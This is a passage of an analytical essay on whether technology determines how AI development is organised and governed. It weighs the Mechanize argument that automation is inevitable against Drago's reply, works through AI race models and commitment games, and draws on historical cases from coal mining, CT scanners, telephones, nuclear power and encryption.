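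This helps to reconcile determinists with historians who see choice everywhere, because both may be right at different scales. A historian who studies one laboratory over three years will see arguments, accidents and personal ambitions. Competition has had little time to weed out mistakes, and a single organisation may have protectors or reserves that help it survive them. Across many states and a century, the accidents partly cancel out and the effects of competition accumulate. The theory is therefore better at explaining why all great powers end up with large AI industries than why Meta released a certain model in October.

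The argument resembles the economic determinism that follows from Williamson's theory, with conquest in place of bankruptcy, and it has similar limits. Competition can eliminate only those organisational forms that significantly weaken the states using them. If a public data centre and a private one could train equally good models, military competition would not favour either. It is unclear whether competition favours open weights, since a state that publishes its models gives them to its rivals but may also win users and allies abroad. The pressure also varies over time. A state with no close rival can keep a wasteful arrangement for decades, while one that is barely ahead may feel that it cannot tolerate any waste.

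Jedlička credits determinists with identifying hard constraints, such as the energy that AI systems need, but criticises them for leaving out opposition. He expects that people who foresee a threatening technology will organise against it, which can slow or redirect it. He also borrows a metaphor from the military historian Alex Roland, who wrote that technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through. An adaptationist would reply that a state may have little choice once its enemy has gone through. This reply is convincing only if the technology quickly gives the enemy a decisive advantage.

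### The argument that automation is inevitable

Three people who run Mechanize, a company devoted to automating the whole economy, have made exactly that claim about AI. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue that AI will replace human workers whatever anyone decides. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. Each technology depends on earlier ones, so technologies can appear only in a certain order.
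2. Inventions tend to appear soon after they become possible, often in several places at once, and isolated civilisations have arrived at similar solutions. There is therefore often only one efficient way to solve a problem.
3. Societies can hold back a technology that has good substitutes, but not one that offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages.
4. AI that fully replaces workers would offer such an advantage, while AI that only assists them would not.
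5. Somebody will therefore build it, and the only choice left to anyone else is whether to help or wait.

The opening steps are close to Heilbroner's. Barnett and colleagues add an example from AI. They estimate that enough computing power to train a GPT-4-level model first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. This suggests that developers quickly use the hardware they have, but it does not show that there was only one way to use it.

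The third step relies on a contrast between nuclear power, which countries could restrict because they had other fuels, and nuclear weapons, which had no substitute. Barnett and colleagues answer the apparent counterexample of human cloning by arguing that it would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage. For the fourth step, they compare a cleaner who has better tools with a robot that cleans by itself. The cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. This is a good reason to expect strong demand for full automation, at least where robots are reliable and cheap enough. It is a weaker argument that every job will be fully automated, because customers may want a person for some of them.

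Even if every step is sound, the conclusion is only about what will be built. The thousand robots could belong to one company, to the owners of the rooms or to a city council, and they would clean equally well. Barnett and colleagues say that certain social structures must emerge at a given stage of development, and mention that the Aztecs and the Spanish both had monarchs, nobles and tax officials. But this describes a form of government very broadly, and their essay does not derive any particular owner or regulator of AI from it. They also concede that states may be able to delay or regulate the *use* of a technology they cannot prevent, which leaves room for most of AI governance.

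The essay ends by inviting readers to apply for a job at Mechanize. This does not refute the argument, but it is a reason to look closely at the claim that an engineer who refuses to help will make no difference. If the company needs particular people to achieve automation sooner, those people have some influence over when it arrives, and perhaps over who controls it.

### Drago's reply

Luke Drago replied to Mechanize in the same month with *Technocalvinism*, a title that refers to John Calvin's doctrine that God has already decided who will be saved. Drago also has a commercial interest, since he co-founded Workshop Labs, which is trying to build AI that serves individual users instead of replacing them.

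Drago accepts that technologies have prerequisites but denies that these determine what comes next. Once computer networks exist, engineers can work first on attacking them or on defending them. He adds that societies have often ignored useful inventions they already had or solved a problem by other means, and that governments made renewable energy competitive by paying for it long before it was profitable. People who foresee a danger can speed up a safer alternative, which he calls differential technological development.

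He also accuses Mechanize of making its claim unfalsifiable. In the essay, Mechanize first claims that inventions appear almost as soon as they are possible, but later restricts this to inventions with an overwhelming advantage. If a possible technology never appears, a determinist can always say that its advantage was too small. The objection is fair as far as it goes, but a determinist could meet it by naming the decisive technologies in advance and saying how soon they must appear. Mechanize has named one, full automation, but has not given a date by which its absence would count against the theory.

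Drago's prediction is also uncertain. He argues that AI that helps people could remain competitive because it has more customers than AI that replaces them. Its makers would therefore learn faster and cut costs, as solar manufacturers did. His argument relied partly on the poor quality of autonomous agents in 2025, and they have improved a great deal since. He also thinks the opportunity may close, because people who have lost their jobs will have less money to spend on tools. So he accepts a good deal of technological constraint, but expects it later than Mechanize does.

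The two sides are closer on governance than on invention. Drago quotes Barnett's earlier estimate of a two-in-three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within a hundred years. Mechanize has answered such fears by arguing that governments already redistribute income on a large scale and that the rich are not powerful enough to stop them. Mechanize therefore treats the distribution of AI's benefits as something taxes and voters can influence. Drago does not trust political institutions to survive once governments no longer need their citizens' work, so he wants ordinary people to own and control AI systems from the beginning.

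### A race in which safety costs speed

Mechanize and its critics disagree about how strong competitive pressure is, and a formal model can make the question more precise. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

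A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team receives 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 it does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers the rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the follower by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake by reducing its own safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about s − Δ. If it holds back, the leader succeeds with probability s, and the follower receives s(1 − e). The follower is indifferent between the two when

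s − Δ = s(1 − e), so that s = Δ/e.

At any higher level of safety, the follower would do better by overtaking. The leader therefore chooses Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is 1 or more. For a lead of 0.3, the results are:

| Enmity, e | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Follower's payoff either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 70% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% | 0.3 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0% | 0.7 |

The technical gap is the same in each row, but the chance of disaster ranges from 70% to zero. Technology still matters in the model because it largely determines how much a team can gain by skimping on safety. But Armstrong and colleagues suggest directing research towards approaches where that gain is small, and they think people can reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims.

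An agreement to share the benefits would work in the same way, although Armstrong and colleagues do not model one. Suppose e = 1, the lead is 0.3, and both teams agree that a successful winner will give the other a third of the value. Winning is then worth two thirds and losing to a successful rival one third. Losing is half as good as winning, as when e = 0.5, so the leader can raise its safety from 0.3 to 0.6. Both teams would benefit, with the leader's expected payoff rising from 0.3 to 0.4, even after giving up a third of the value, and the follower's from 0 to 0.2.

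It is less clear that the leader would pay. Once it has a working AI, it no longer needs the follower to hold back and could keep everything. A follower that foresees this will race as before. This is a version of Williamson's hold-up problem. His remedy of mutual exposure might help if, for example, the follower received shares in the leader's company before agreeing to hold back. Without such security, the bargain may fail even though the technology permits it.

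### Knowledge and the number of teams

The size of the lead is partly luck. Armstrong and colleagues assumed that each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, where a low μ means that cutting corners counts for more than skill. They then compared teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. With μ = 0.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

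| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 75% | 50% | 90% | 80% |
| Only its own | 83% | 78% | 92% | 86% |
| Everyone's | 83% | 67% | 92% | 83% |

In every case compared, the danger is lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor one another's, since a team that does not know it is behind has less reason to take desperate risks. But if teams already know their own capabilities and are only moderately hostile, it is safer for them to know one another's as well. A rule requiring developers to disclose their progress could therefore increase or reduce the danger. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that agreements depend on.

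With these values, five teams are more dangerous than two. That could be an argument for merging developers, but a merged developer would also have more power over customers and governments, a drawback the model does not include.

The model may exaggerate the pressure on companies because it has only one winner. Moonshot caught up with Anthropic late and could still attract users. When second place is worth something, the follower loses less by letting the leader finish first, which means a lower e in the model. The assumption of a single winner is more plausible for two governments that each believe the first to build a sufficiently powerful AI could dominate the other.

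### When commitments and sanctions change behaviour

Armstrong and colleagues explain how a race can make teams careless, but do not say when a regulator should intervene. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) study when a sanction would help. In their model, two teams advance over many rounds towards a large prize. Safe development has a cost and proceeds at speed 1. Unsafe development has no cost and proceeds at a higher speed, v, but a team that chooses it has a probability p of suffering a setback and losing everything. Teams that finish together share the prize.

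If the prize is large and the race is short, the small costs and earnings along the way hardly matter. With v = 1.5 and p = 0.5, a team's payoffs, measured in prizes per unit of time, are then approximately:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Team is safe | 0.5 | 0 |
| Team is unsafe | 0.75 | 0.375 |

Each team does better by being unsafe, whatever its rival does, yet both would do better if both were safe. In general, two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones when p is greater than 1 − 1/v. Unsafe development still spreads as long as it earns more on average against an even mix of the two kinds of rival, which happens when p is less than 1 − 1/(3v). Between these two values, what is good for one team conflicts with what is good for both. At v = 1.5 there are three zones:

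| Risk of a setback, p | What teams do without rules | What is best for the two teams |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 33% to 78% | Unsafe | Safe |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe |

If shortcuts double the speed, the middle zone runs from 50% to 83%. A sanction on all risky work can help in the middle zone but makes the teams worse off in the lowest one. A regulator would have to know both the risk and the value of a shortcut to tell which zone applies, and it is unlikely to know either when a technology is new.

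Han and colleagues propose letting teams choose whether to make a binding promise. If both promise to be safe and one breaks its word, either the other team slows it down, at some disadvantage to itself, or an outside institution does. A team that refuses to promise faces no penalty, but a cautious rival will then stop taking precautions, so refusing gives it no advantage. In simulations where teams copy more successful ones, such promises led to more safety in the middle zone than punishment alone, without discouraging risk-taking in the lowest zone.

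This supports the idea that a contract can change behaviour while the technology stays the same, but only if someone can detect a broken promise and impose a penalty that hurts. Competition law, which the model ignores, may also restrict such contracts between companies. A more serious problem is that a setback in this model harms only the team that took the risk. Han and colleagues find that unsafe development is best in the lowest zone because they count only the two teams' payoffs. A 30% risk of a failed product may be worth taking for a company and its rival, but a 30% risk of a disaster that kills bystanders is not. Including harm to the public would widen the range in which restraint is worthwhile, but the teams would have no reason of their own to agree to the extra restraint.

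### How people play the game

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a similar race on people playing in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round. A player who won or tied could still suffer a setback, which became more likely the more often they had chosen unsafely, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

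Fernández Domingos and Han found no difference in how safely people played under those three maximums, though they had predicted one before collecting the data. One might have expected much safer play at 90% than at 60%, because at the same speed the three maximums fall into the three zones of the earlier model, although the games differ in other ways. The researchers also predicted that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices, but found no such effect.

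Fernández Domingos and Han then searched the data, 2,888 decisions by 338 people, for other patterns. The most reliable was that the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after the opponent had made one. The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just made safe choices, the one ahead was less likely to make an unsafe choice next, but this difference was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). For players who had just made an unsafe choice, the estimates add up to a small effect in the opposite direction. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment would have to confirm them.

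If players really do respond to their opponents, competition does not push them all equally towards risk. One player's caution can make the other more cautious, so the opening moves matter. In an evolutionary model that Fernández Domingos and Han built to interpret the results, the most successful strategy was to start safely at the highest level of risk, or unsafely at the intermediate level, and then respond to the opponent.

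These participants played for themselves in a short game, without shareholders, colleagues or generals to answer to. The type of player also seems to matter. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had frontier language models play the same race and found that the models adopted more extreme policies than the human participants. Neither group is a good substitute for the board of an AI company.

### Conclusions that come from the assumptions

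Some models produce a race to the bottom because their assumptions leave no other outcome. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes two competing economies, each of which values its own AI capability minus a multiple, ψ, of its rival's:

U = own capability − ψ × rival's capability.

If work on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend, slows the growth of capability, each economy reduces that work to the lowest viable level. The paper attributes this to rivalry, but it also happens when ψ is zero and neither economy cares about the other. The formula gives no value to safety, so any effort put into it is a loss. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, a disaster leaves even the winning team with nothing, and a leader who is far enough ahead chooses complete safety.

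More detailed models need numbers that nobody has measured. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) simulates whether countries join, comply with and later abandon agreements to restrain AI development by restarting it. It uses illustrative estimates of what each country values and of the cost of monitoring, and it does not include repeated renegotiation. Simpler models have the same problem. In the worked example, lowering e from 1 to 0.3 removes all the danger, but no one knows the value of e between American and Chinese developers, or whether a company and its government would give it the same value.

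None of these models includes a choice between governance forms. A "team" could be a private company, a ministry or several companies renting the same data centre, and the equations would be identical. The models can therefore help to explain why a developer might cut back on safety, but not why it rents its chips or keeps its weights private. *Agreements Have a Clock* also does not model how AI companies and governments in the same country would respond to one another. A model that treats a country as a single player cannot represent a government that signs an agreement its own companies would rather break, or a company that wants a rule its government refuses to pass.

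## Studies of earlier technologies

The racing models treat teams as interchangeable, so they give no reason to expect a team to be a company rather than a ministry. Researchers who study older industries can examine the question directly by comparing how organisations with the same or similar equipment arrange their work.

### Factories in south Essex

The British sociologist Joan Woodward found one of the clearest links between technology and structure. In the mid-1950s her team surveyed 100 manufacturers in south Essex, almost all the local firms with at least 100 employees. Management textbooks gave every firm the same advice on matters such as how many subordinates a manager should have. Woodward found that firms varied widely and that those following the advice did no better than the rest. She found a pattern only when she sorted 80 of the firms by production method.

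| Production system | Firms | Levels of management (median) | Workers per first-line supervisor (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single items and small batches | 24 | 3 | 23 |
| Large batches and mass production | 31 | 4 | 48 |
| Continuous processes, such as oil refining | 25 | 6 | 15 |

Repetitive work on an assembly line lets one supervisor oversee many people. A refinery needs few workers, but their mistakes are expensive, so it has more managers per worker. Woodward also found that the commercially successful firms tended to be close to the median for their group. This fits determinism, because it suggests that firms with an unsuitable structure do worse. But she compared firms at a single point in time, and no group had more than 31 of them, so each group had few successful firms.

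Later work found a weaker link between technology and structure. In 1969 David Hickson, Derek Pugh and Diana Pheysey reported that, in 46 organisations around Birmingham, size predicted structure better than technology did. Technology mainly affected jobs close to production. This is compatible with Joan Woodward's findings in Essex if production dominates a small firm but is only one activity among many in a large one. The encyclopedia entry *Woodward, Joan* accepts that technology accounted for many of the differences she found, but calls the charge of determinism against her unjust. Batch production fitted her scheme least well, and in her next project she tested whether the way managers set and checked targets explained the variation there.

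Woodward's measurements also concern the internal organisation of firms. Six levels of management may suit a refinery, but private and state oil companies can both have six. Her survey supports Heilbroner's claim that machinery influences how people supervise work, but it does not show whether machinery influences who owns it.

### Two ways to work a coal face

Even inside an organisation, the same machines may allow more than one way of dividing the work. *Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting* (1951), by the psychologist Eric Trist and the former miner Ken Bamforth, describes how mechanisation changed British coal mines. Miners had previously worked in pairs or small groups, choosing their own workmates and doing every task themselves. Mechanical cutters and conveyors made it possible to mine a single long face, and managers divided the job among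 about forty men on three shifts, one to cut the coal, one to move the conveyor and one to load the coal.

Coal miners on different shifts depended on one another but rarely met, and managers paid them for separate tasks. If one shift left its work unfinished, the next had to deal with it. Trist and Bamforth interviewed about twenty informants over two years and linked this arrangement to absenteeism, mutual blame and low output. The interviews could not show that the mining machines would have worked as well under another arrangement.

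*Organizational Choice* (1963), by Trist and other colleagues, compared two teams of about forty men who worked the same seam in the Durham coalfield with the same equipment. The conventional team divided the work into fixed jobs. In the other, known as a composite team, the men shared a single payment, moved between jobs and continued with whatever task the previous shift had left. The composite team reached 95% of the face's estimated potential output, against 78% for the conventional team. The composite team also lost fewer shifts to absence, about 8% against 20%.

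With only two teams compared, some of the gap may come from the particular men, and because their pay also differed, the gap cannot be credited to job-sharing alone. The comparison still shows that longwall machinery did not require fixed jobs. The composite method never became general in British mining, and a determinist could object that a better arrangement should have displaced the worse one. But the mines had belonged to the state since 1947 and faced little competition from one another, so an inferior arrangement could survive for a long time.

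### Identical scanners in two hospitals

For *Technology as an Occasion for Structuring* (1986), the sociologist Stephen Barley studied the radiology departments of two Massachusetts hospitals, which he called Suburban and Urban, as they began using identical CT scanners. These machines combine X-rays from many angles into images of slices of the body. Barley observed doctors and technologists (the staff who operate the scanners) before the machines arrived and for nearly nine months afterwards. *A Dynamic Theory of Expertise and Occupational Boundaries in New Technology Implementation* (Black, Carlile and Repenning, 2004) describes his findings in detail.

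Suburban started with a radiologist and two technologists who knew CT, and two technologists who did not. The radiologist often explained his preferences, and within three weeks he was letting the technologists decide more for themselves. Urban had one doctor with CT experience and another who had kept up with the literature, but its eight technologists had worked only with other kinds of imaging. The doctors gave orders without reasons, sometimes contradicted themselves and took over the controls. The technologists could see no pattern in the orders, so they kept asking for instructions. The doctors decided that the technologists were not trying to learn, and controlled them more tightly.

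Both hospitals later brought in radiologists who did not know CT. At Suburban, technologists discreetly taught doctors who were supposed to be their superiors. The doctors became anxious and hostile and withdrew to their office, leaving the technologists to make routine scanning decisions. At Urban, managers had also transferred the four technologists whom the doctors considered least competent. The new doctors there were much more willing to ask for help. They stayed in the scanning room and kept more of their authority, although technologists also began to make some of the decisions.

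Technologists gained some independence in both departments, as a determinist can point out, perhaps because any machine that senior staff do not understand gives power to those who do. But the scanner did not determine how much power they gained or whether doctors stayed involved. Still, the two departments differed from the start in who had which skills, and neither arrangement came from a bargain between doctors and technologists, so the case is better evidence against determinism than for contractual choice. In a simulation that Black and colleagues built from Barley's observations, a hospital is likely to benefit from the scanner soonest when doctors and technologists are similarly skilled at operating it. Their explanation depends on staffing, which a hospital can change without changing the machine.

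The differences Barley found between the two hospitals are also small by the standards of governance. Doctors made the diagnoses in both hospitals, and the scanner did not change who owned either one. Evidence on ownership and on the terms on which parties trade comes mainly from economists who tested Williamson's theory.

### Coal contracts and car parts

Williamson's theory predicts that trading partners will sign longer contracts, or come under one owner, when each would lose more by leaving. The economist Paul Joskow tested the first prediction in *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments* (1987), using 277 contracts between American coal suppliers and electricity companies. Some power stations stand at the mouth of a mine and cannot get coal cheaply from anywhere else, while the mine has no other customer nearby. After allowing for other differences, Joskow estimated that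 contracts for these plants ran more than a decade longer than the rest.

He also found that contracts were longer for coal from the western United States, where mines are large and buyers have fewer alternatives, than for coal from the East, where there are many mines and better transport links. Contracts for larger yearly quantities lasted longer too. This fits Williamson's idea of dedicated assets, since a mine that expands for one big customer may struggle to sell the extra coal to others.

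These results fit determinism almost as well as they fit Williamson's theory. The location of the coal was fixed, and the size of western mines depends a good deal on geology. If physical facts create dependence and dependence leads to long contracts, then physical facts largely explain the contracts. But electricity companies chose to build at the mine when they could have carried the coal to a plant near their customers, and accepted the dependence in return for lower transport costs. Some owned the mine, and others signed contracts lasting several decades. Geography made short, casual arrangements unattractive but did not determine which of the two durable arrangements a company used, as technological constraint predicts.

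Kirk Monteverde and David Teece tested the prediction about ownership in *Supplier Switching Costs and Vertical Integration in the Automobile Industry* (1982). They studied 133 car components at General Motors and Ford, and counted a component as made in-house if the company produced at least 80% of what it needed. An engineer rated the engineering effort needed to develop each component. They reasoned that whoever develops a complicated part learns things nobody else knows, so a car company that leaves the work to a supplier will find that supplier hard to replace.

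Components that needed more engineering were significantly more likely to be made in-house. The size of the effect is difficult to express as one number, because in the statistical model that Monteverde and Teece used (a probit), an extra point on the engineer's scale matters most for components that are about as likely to be made in-house as bought. A determinist could again say that the complexity of a gearbox is a fact of engineering. The difference between companies is harder to explain that way, because General Motors made more of its components than Ford even after controlling for the type of part and the engineering effort.

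Both studies are observational. Companies choose designs, locations and contracts together, so a manager who already planned to own a factory might choose a more specialised design for it. The correlation would then partly reflect the effect of organisation on technology.

### Simultaneous discovery

The studies so far examine how people organise existing technologies. Determinists have also collected evidence about whether the technology itself was bound to appear. In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), the sociologist Robert Merton described a study he carried out with Elinor Barber of 264 discoveries that more than one person had made independently. Of these, 179 had two discoverers, and a few had as many as nine. Merton concluded that such repetition is the normal pattern in science and that discoveries made only once need special explanation.

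Different people have also arrived at the same invention independently. In *What Technology Wants*, Kevin Kelly (2010) cites at least six men who claimed to have independently applied electricity to railways, and argues that technology would develop in much the same order if history were repeated. Barnett and colleagues mention the modern process for smelting aluminium, which Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France discovered separately in 1886.

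A collection of repeated discoveries cannot show how common repetition is, because the researcher chose the cases for being repeated. Merton replied that many scientists abandon a project when someone else publishes first, so many duplicates are never recorded. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, since any discovery with one known author could have had a duplicate that somebody abandoned. The number of duplicates also depends on how similar two discoveries must be to count as the same. For example, people who thought of putting an electric motor on rails may have had very different machines in mind.

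The determinists may be right about invention. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876, which suggests that someone would soon have produced a telephone without either man. American patent law then gave Bell's company control of the business for years, and the country's network developed under private ownership. In Britain, the Post Office took over nearly the whole telephone system in 1912. Both countries got the telephone at about the time it became possible, but its ownership differed between them for most of the twentieth century.

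### Competition between states

If competition forces societies to accept new technology, they should accept it faster when competition is stronger. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System* (2021), tested this across nearly 160 countries and two centuries. They observe that most countries get most of their technology from abroad, and that established businesses lobby governments to keep it out. A government gives in to this lobbying more readily when it has little to fear from other states.

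In their formal model, a country may get into a dispute with a rival whose strength lies anywhere between −γ and γ. The two fight only if their strengths differ by less than Δ, because otherwise the weaker one backs down. The chance that a random rival is close enough to fight is Δ/γ, as long as all strengths within Δ of the country's own fall inside the range. With Δ = 0.5, this chance is 50% when γ = 1 and 25% when γ = 2. When power is very unequal, a modest technical improvement seldom changes the outcome of a dispute, so a government has less reason to defy the businesses that oppose it.

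Milner and Solstad measured inequality of power with an index that is 0 when all states have equal shares of the world's population, military resources and heavy industry, and 1 when a single state has everything. They compared it with the growth in per-person use of twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, from 1820 to 2008. A fall of one standard deviation in the index, from its average of 0.28 to 0.24, was associated with use growing by 5.6% a year instead of 4.26%. Changes in the index helped to predict later changes in adoption, but not the reverse.

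The main analysis has 82,567 observations, but the evidence is weaker than that number suggests. The concentration of world power has only one value per year, so there are fewer than 200 values, and they change slowly. Milner and Solstad therefore repeated the test with one observation per year and found that concentration alone accounted for about 40% of the variation in the worldwide pace of technology adoption. When they added the world's average level of democracy, the estimated effect of concentration fell by about a third, so some of the apparent effect of international rivalry may come from domestic political change.

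They also looked at Sweden, whose parliament had debated and rejected state money for railways for over twenty-five years. One of the opponents' complaints was that trains might spread cholera. Attempts to raise private capital had also failed. When the Crimean War broke out in October 1853, Swedish politicians began to worry about the balance of power in Europe. The government soon decided to build the main lines, and the future finance minister, Johan August Gripenstedt, compared railways to fortifications. Everyone in the debate already knew that trains could carry troops, so the threat changed the policy, rather than any advance in engineering.

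Sweden's experience supports the theory that military competition overcomes resistance to technology, but it also shows that the theory explains little about ownership. A historian quoted by Milner and Solstad wrote that it was "by no means predetermined" that Swedish railways would be public. Private companies had built Britain's network, and Sweden combined state main lines with private branches whose foreign loans needed a state guarantee. International pressure helps to explain why Sweden got railways in the 1850s, but the shortage of willing investors seems to better explain why the state built the main lines.

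### Nuclear power and nuclear weapons

The same theory implies that attempts to hold back a valuable technology will fail when competition is strong. Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, doubts that they fail as often as people assume. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) points to a surprising number of strategically promising technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, although many contemporaries had thought them inevitable. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases, but warns that many need much more investigation. The best-known cases are easier to judge if one asks whether restraint stopped the technology, delayed it or only changed how people organised it.

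American electricity companies cancelled more than 100 planned nuclear reactors from the 1970s onwards, while France, over much of the same period, built more than fifty and came to get most of its electricity from them. The availability of other fuels, which Barnett and colleagues stress, explains this contrast reasonably well, because France had little oil or gas and its coal was running down. It does not explain the difference in ownership. A state company ran the French plants and mostly private companies ran the American ones, even though French engineers initially worked from an American reactor design. France had nationalised its electricity industry in 1946, before it had any reactors, so a state company was already in place to own them.

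Nuclear weapons are the determinist's best example, since several states built them despite efforts to prevent it. But the weapons spread far more slowly than many had feared. In 1963 President Kennedy spoke of a world in the 1970s with 15 to 25 nuclear-armed states, and today there are nine. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Milner and Solstad mention studies showing that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to limit the spread, and suggest that this was easier because the two countries held so much of the world's power. Restraint delayed or prevented the development of nuclear weapons in many countries, though it did not stop it altogether.

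Nuclear weapons needed rules about ownership and inspection, which governments negotiated and sometimes changed. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would own or control all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because it wanted the Americans to give up their bombs before inspections began. This dispute over the order of steps suggests that at least some of the difficulty lay in the plan's terms, though a determinist may conclude that international ownership was never workable between such rivals.

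In 1946, the US Congress transferred control of the bomb from the army to a civilian commission. It also required the government to own all enriched uranium and plutonium in the country, then allowed private ownership in 1964, when both materials were still just as suitable for bombs. No state lets a private company decide when to use a nuclear weapon, which supports Winner's view that the bomb requires central command. But this requirement left considerable room for contracts in weapons design. The University of California managed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory under contract for more than sixty years.

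Nuclear inspection arrangements depended on bargaining power as well as physics. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, obliges most members to accept international inspections of their nuclear material, but exempts the five states that had tested a weapon before 1967. Many governments accepted these unequal terms because they feared a neighbour's bomb or wanted help with civilian reactors. Brazil and Argentina, which had both been developing nuclear technology outside the treaty, agreed on more equal terms in 1991. They set up a joint agency that sends inspectors from each country to the other's plants, an arrangement that resembles Williamson's remedy of mutual exposure.

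### Cloning and encryption

Human reproductive cloning, which many countries forbid, is the closest example of a technology stopped by restraint. Scientists in Scotland cloned a sheep in 1996, and a Chinese team announced the first monkeys cloned by the same method in 2018, but nobody has produced a confirmed human clone. Only about one human generation has passed since the sheep was cloned, and as Barnett and colleagues point out, the case cannot show what would happen to a technology with quick rewards. It does show that curiosity and technical feasibility are not enough to make an invention appear promptly, which weakens the simpler claim that inventions arrive as soon as they can.

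Britain banned reproductive cloning in 2001 but allowed scientists to clone embryos for medical research under a licence, while some other countries banned both. The laboratory technique is largely the same for both until somebody places the embryo in a womb, so the British law separates two uses of one technology.

The American attempt to control encryption in the 1990s was much less successful. The government classified strong encryption software as a munition, which made it illegal to export without permission. It also promoted the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted telephone calls while letting officials obtain a copy of the key. Barnett and colleagues write that these efforts collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. The Clipper chip did fail about that quickly, but most of the export restrictions lasted until January 2000. In the meantime, American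 companies sold deliberately weakened versions of their software abroad. Some of the weak settings remained in use, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could still exploit them.

Export controls delayed strong encryption in ordinary products without preventing its development. The dispute over the Clipper chip was about a form of governance, because the chip left encryption strong and the question was who would hold the keys. Its failure is good evidence that governments struggle to impose such an arrangement when people can copy the alternative for free and companies expect foreign customers to reject products that include it. Encryption is also unusually cheap to reproduce. Enriching uranium takes a large plant that inspectors can find, which explains much of why controls on nuclear material have lasted so much longer.

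### Whether divergent histories count as evidence

These cases are all recent. Historians know of much larger differences between earlier societies, but determinists often set them aside. Maas (2026), in *No True Scotland*, argues that they do so too easily. The title adapts the "no true Scotsman" fallacy, in which someone protects a generalisation by declaring that the exceptions are not genuine. A determinist can likewise dismiss a society that took an unusual path by saying that it was not a real technological civilisation.

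Maas examines several standards for making that judgement and finds problems with each. If a civilisation must have monumental buildings, a standing army and a bureaucracy, the finding that all civilisations developed these things is circular. That standard also excludes people without an obvious hierarchy who carried out enormous projects, such as the farmers who built Silbury Hill in southern England, a mound comparable in volume and age to the pyramids of Giza. Judging societies by what survives favours those that built in stone. In the second century the Kushan empire built wooden towers over 120 metres tall near modern Peshawar, but lightning eventually burned them down. Survival against rivals is also a flawed test, because states with more complex technology sometimes fell to enemies who lacked it.

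The argument bears directly on the comparison between the Aztecs and the Spanish that Barnett and colleagues use to show that societies converge. Maas mentions the Indus Valley civilisation, which had cities, trade, monuments and a script but seems to have been much more egalitarian than other early states. Cahokia, in North America, was a complex hierarchical society without writing. Neither example disproves a general tendency to converge, and Maas does not claim to know how strong that tendency is. Maas proposes that historians admit such cases as evidence and weigh each one, while accepting that we usually learn more from societies closer to our own.

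In the 1990s, Heilbroner returned to the subject and argued that capitalism creates an "economic force field" that guides technical change. Before capitalism, a society could ignore a useful invention for centuries. Once firms compete for profit, they look for the same savings and copy whatever works, so one can say much more about the path of technology in nineteenth-century America than in ancient Rome. On this view, ancient societies did diverge in their use of technology, but that divergence is no guide to what happens under capitalism. This is a better reply for determinists than questioning whether a society was civilised.

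Maas answers that the break between the two periods is less sharp than it looks, since farming societies also innovated, and that scholars still disagree about what caused the industrial revolution. If cheap coal was decisive, few earlier choices mattered, but other choices did if the revolution depended on printing or a culture of improvement. This uncertainty makes it hard to dismiss an old technology as a dead end, but it does not answer Heilbroner's main point, which is about how competition works now. Modern evidence is more useful for that, because longwall mines, telephones and reactors all belong to the industrial age and people still organised them in different ways. Heilbroner's force field may limit which machines people use much more than who owns them.

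In a companion essay, *Technically Lost*, Maas looked for technologies that people once had and then lost. The results partly favour the determinists. Many techniques disappeared for centuries, but somebody nearly always recovered them or found an equivalent. Maas's list of permanent losses is very short, though the true number may be higher because the list cannot include technologies that left no trace.

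Temporary losses can last a long time, even under intense competition. The Royal Navy had adopted lemon juice against scurvy by 1799, which gave it an obvious advantage at sea, yet it switched to an ineffective substitute in 1860 and did not recover the cure until the early twentieth century. More recently, American weapons makers had lost the method for producing Fogbank, a secret material used in nuclear warheads, by the end of the 1980s, and engineers had to work it out again in the 2000s. A country that stops making something may need years to restart even if it keeps all the documents, because much of the knowledge was held by people who have left or built into tools that nobody makes any more.

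## Measurements of how far computing power can be controlled

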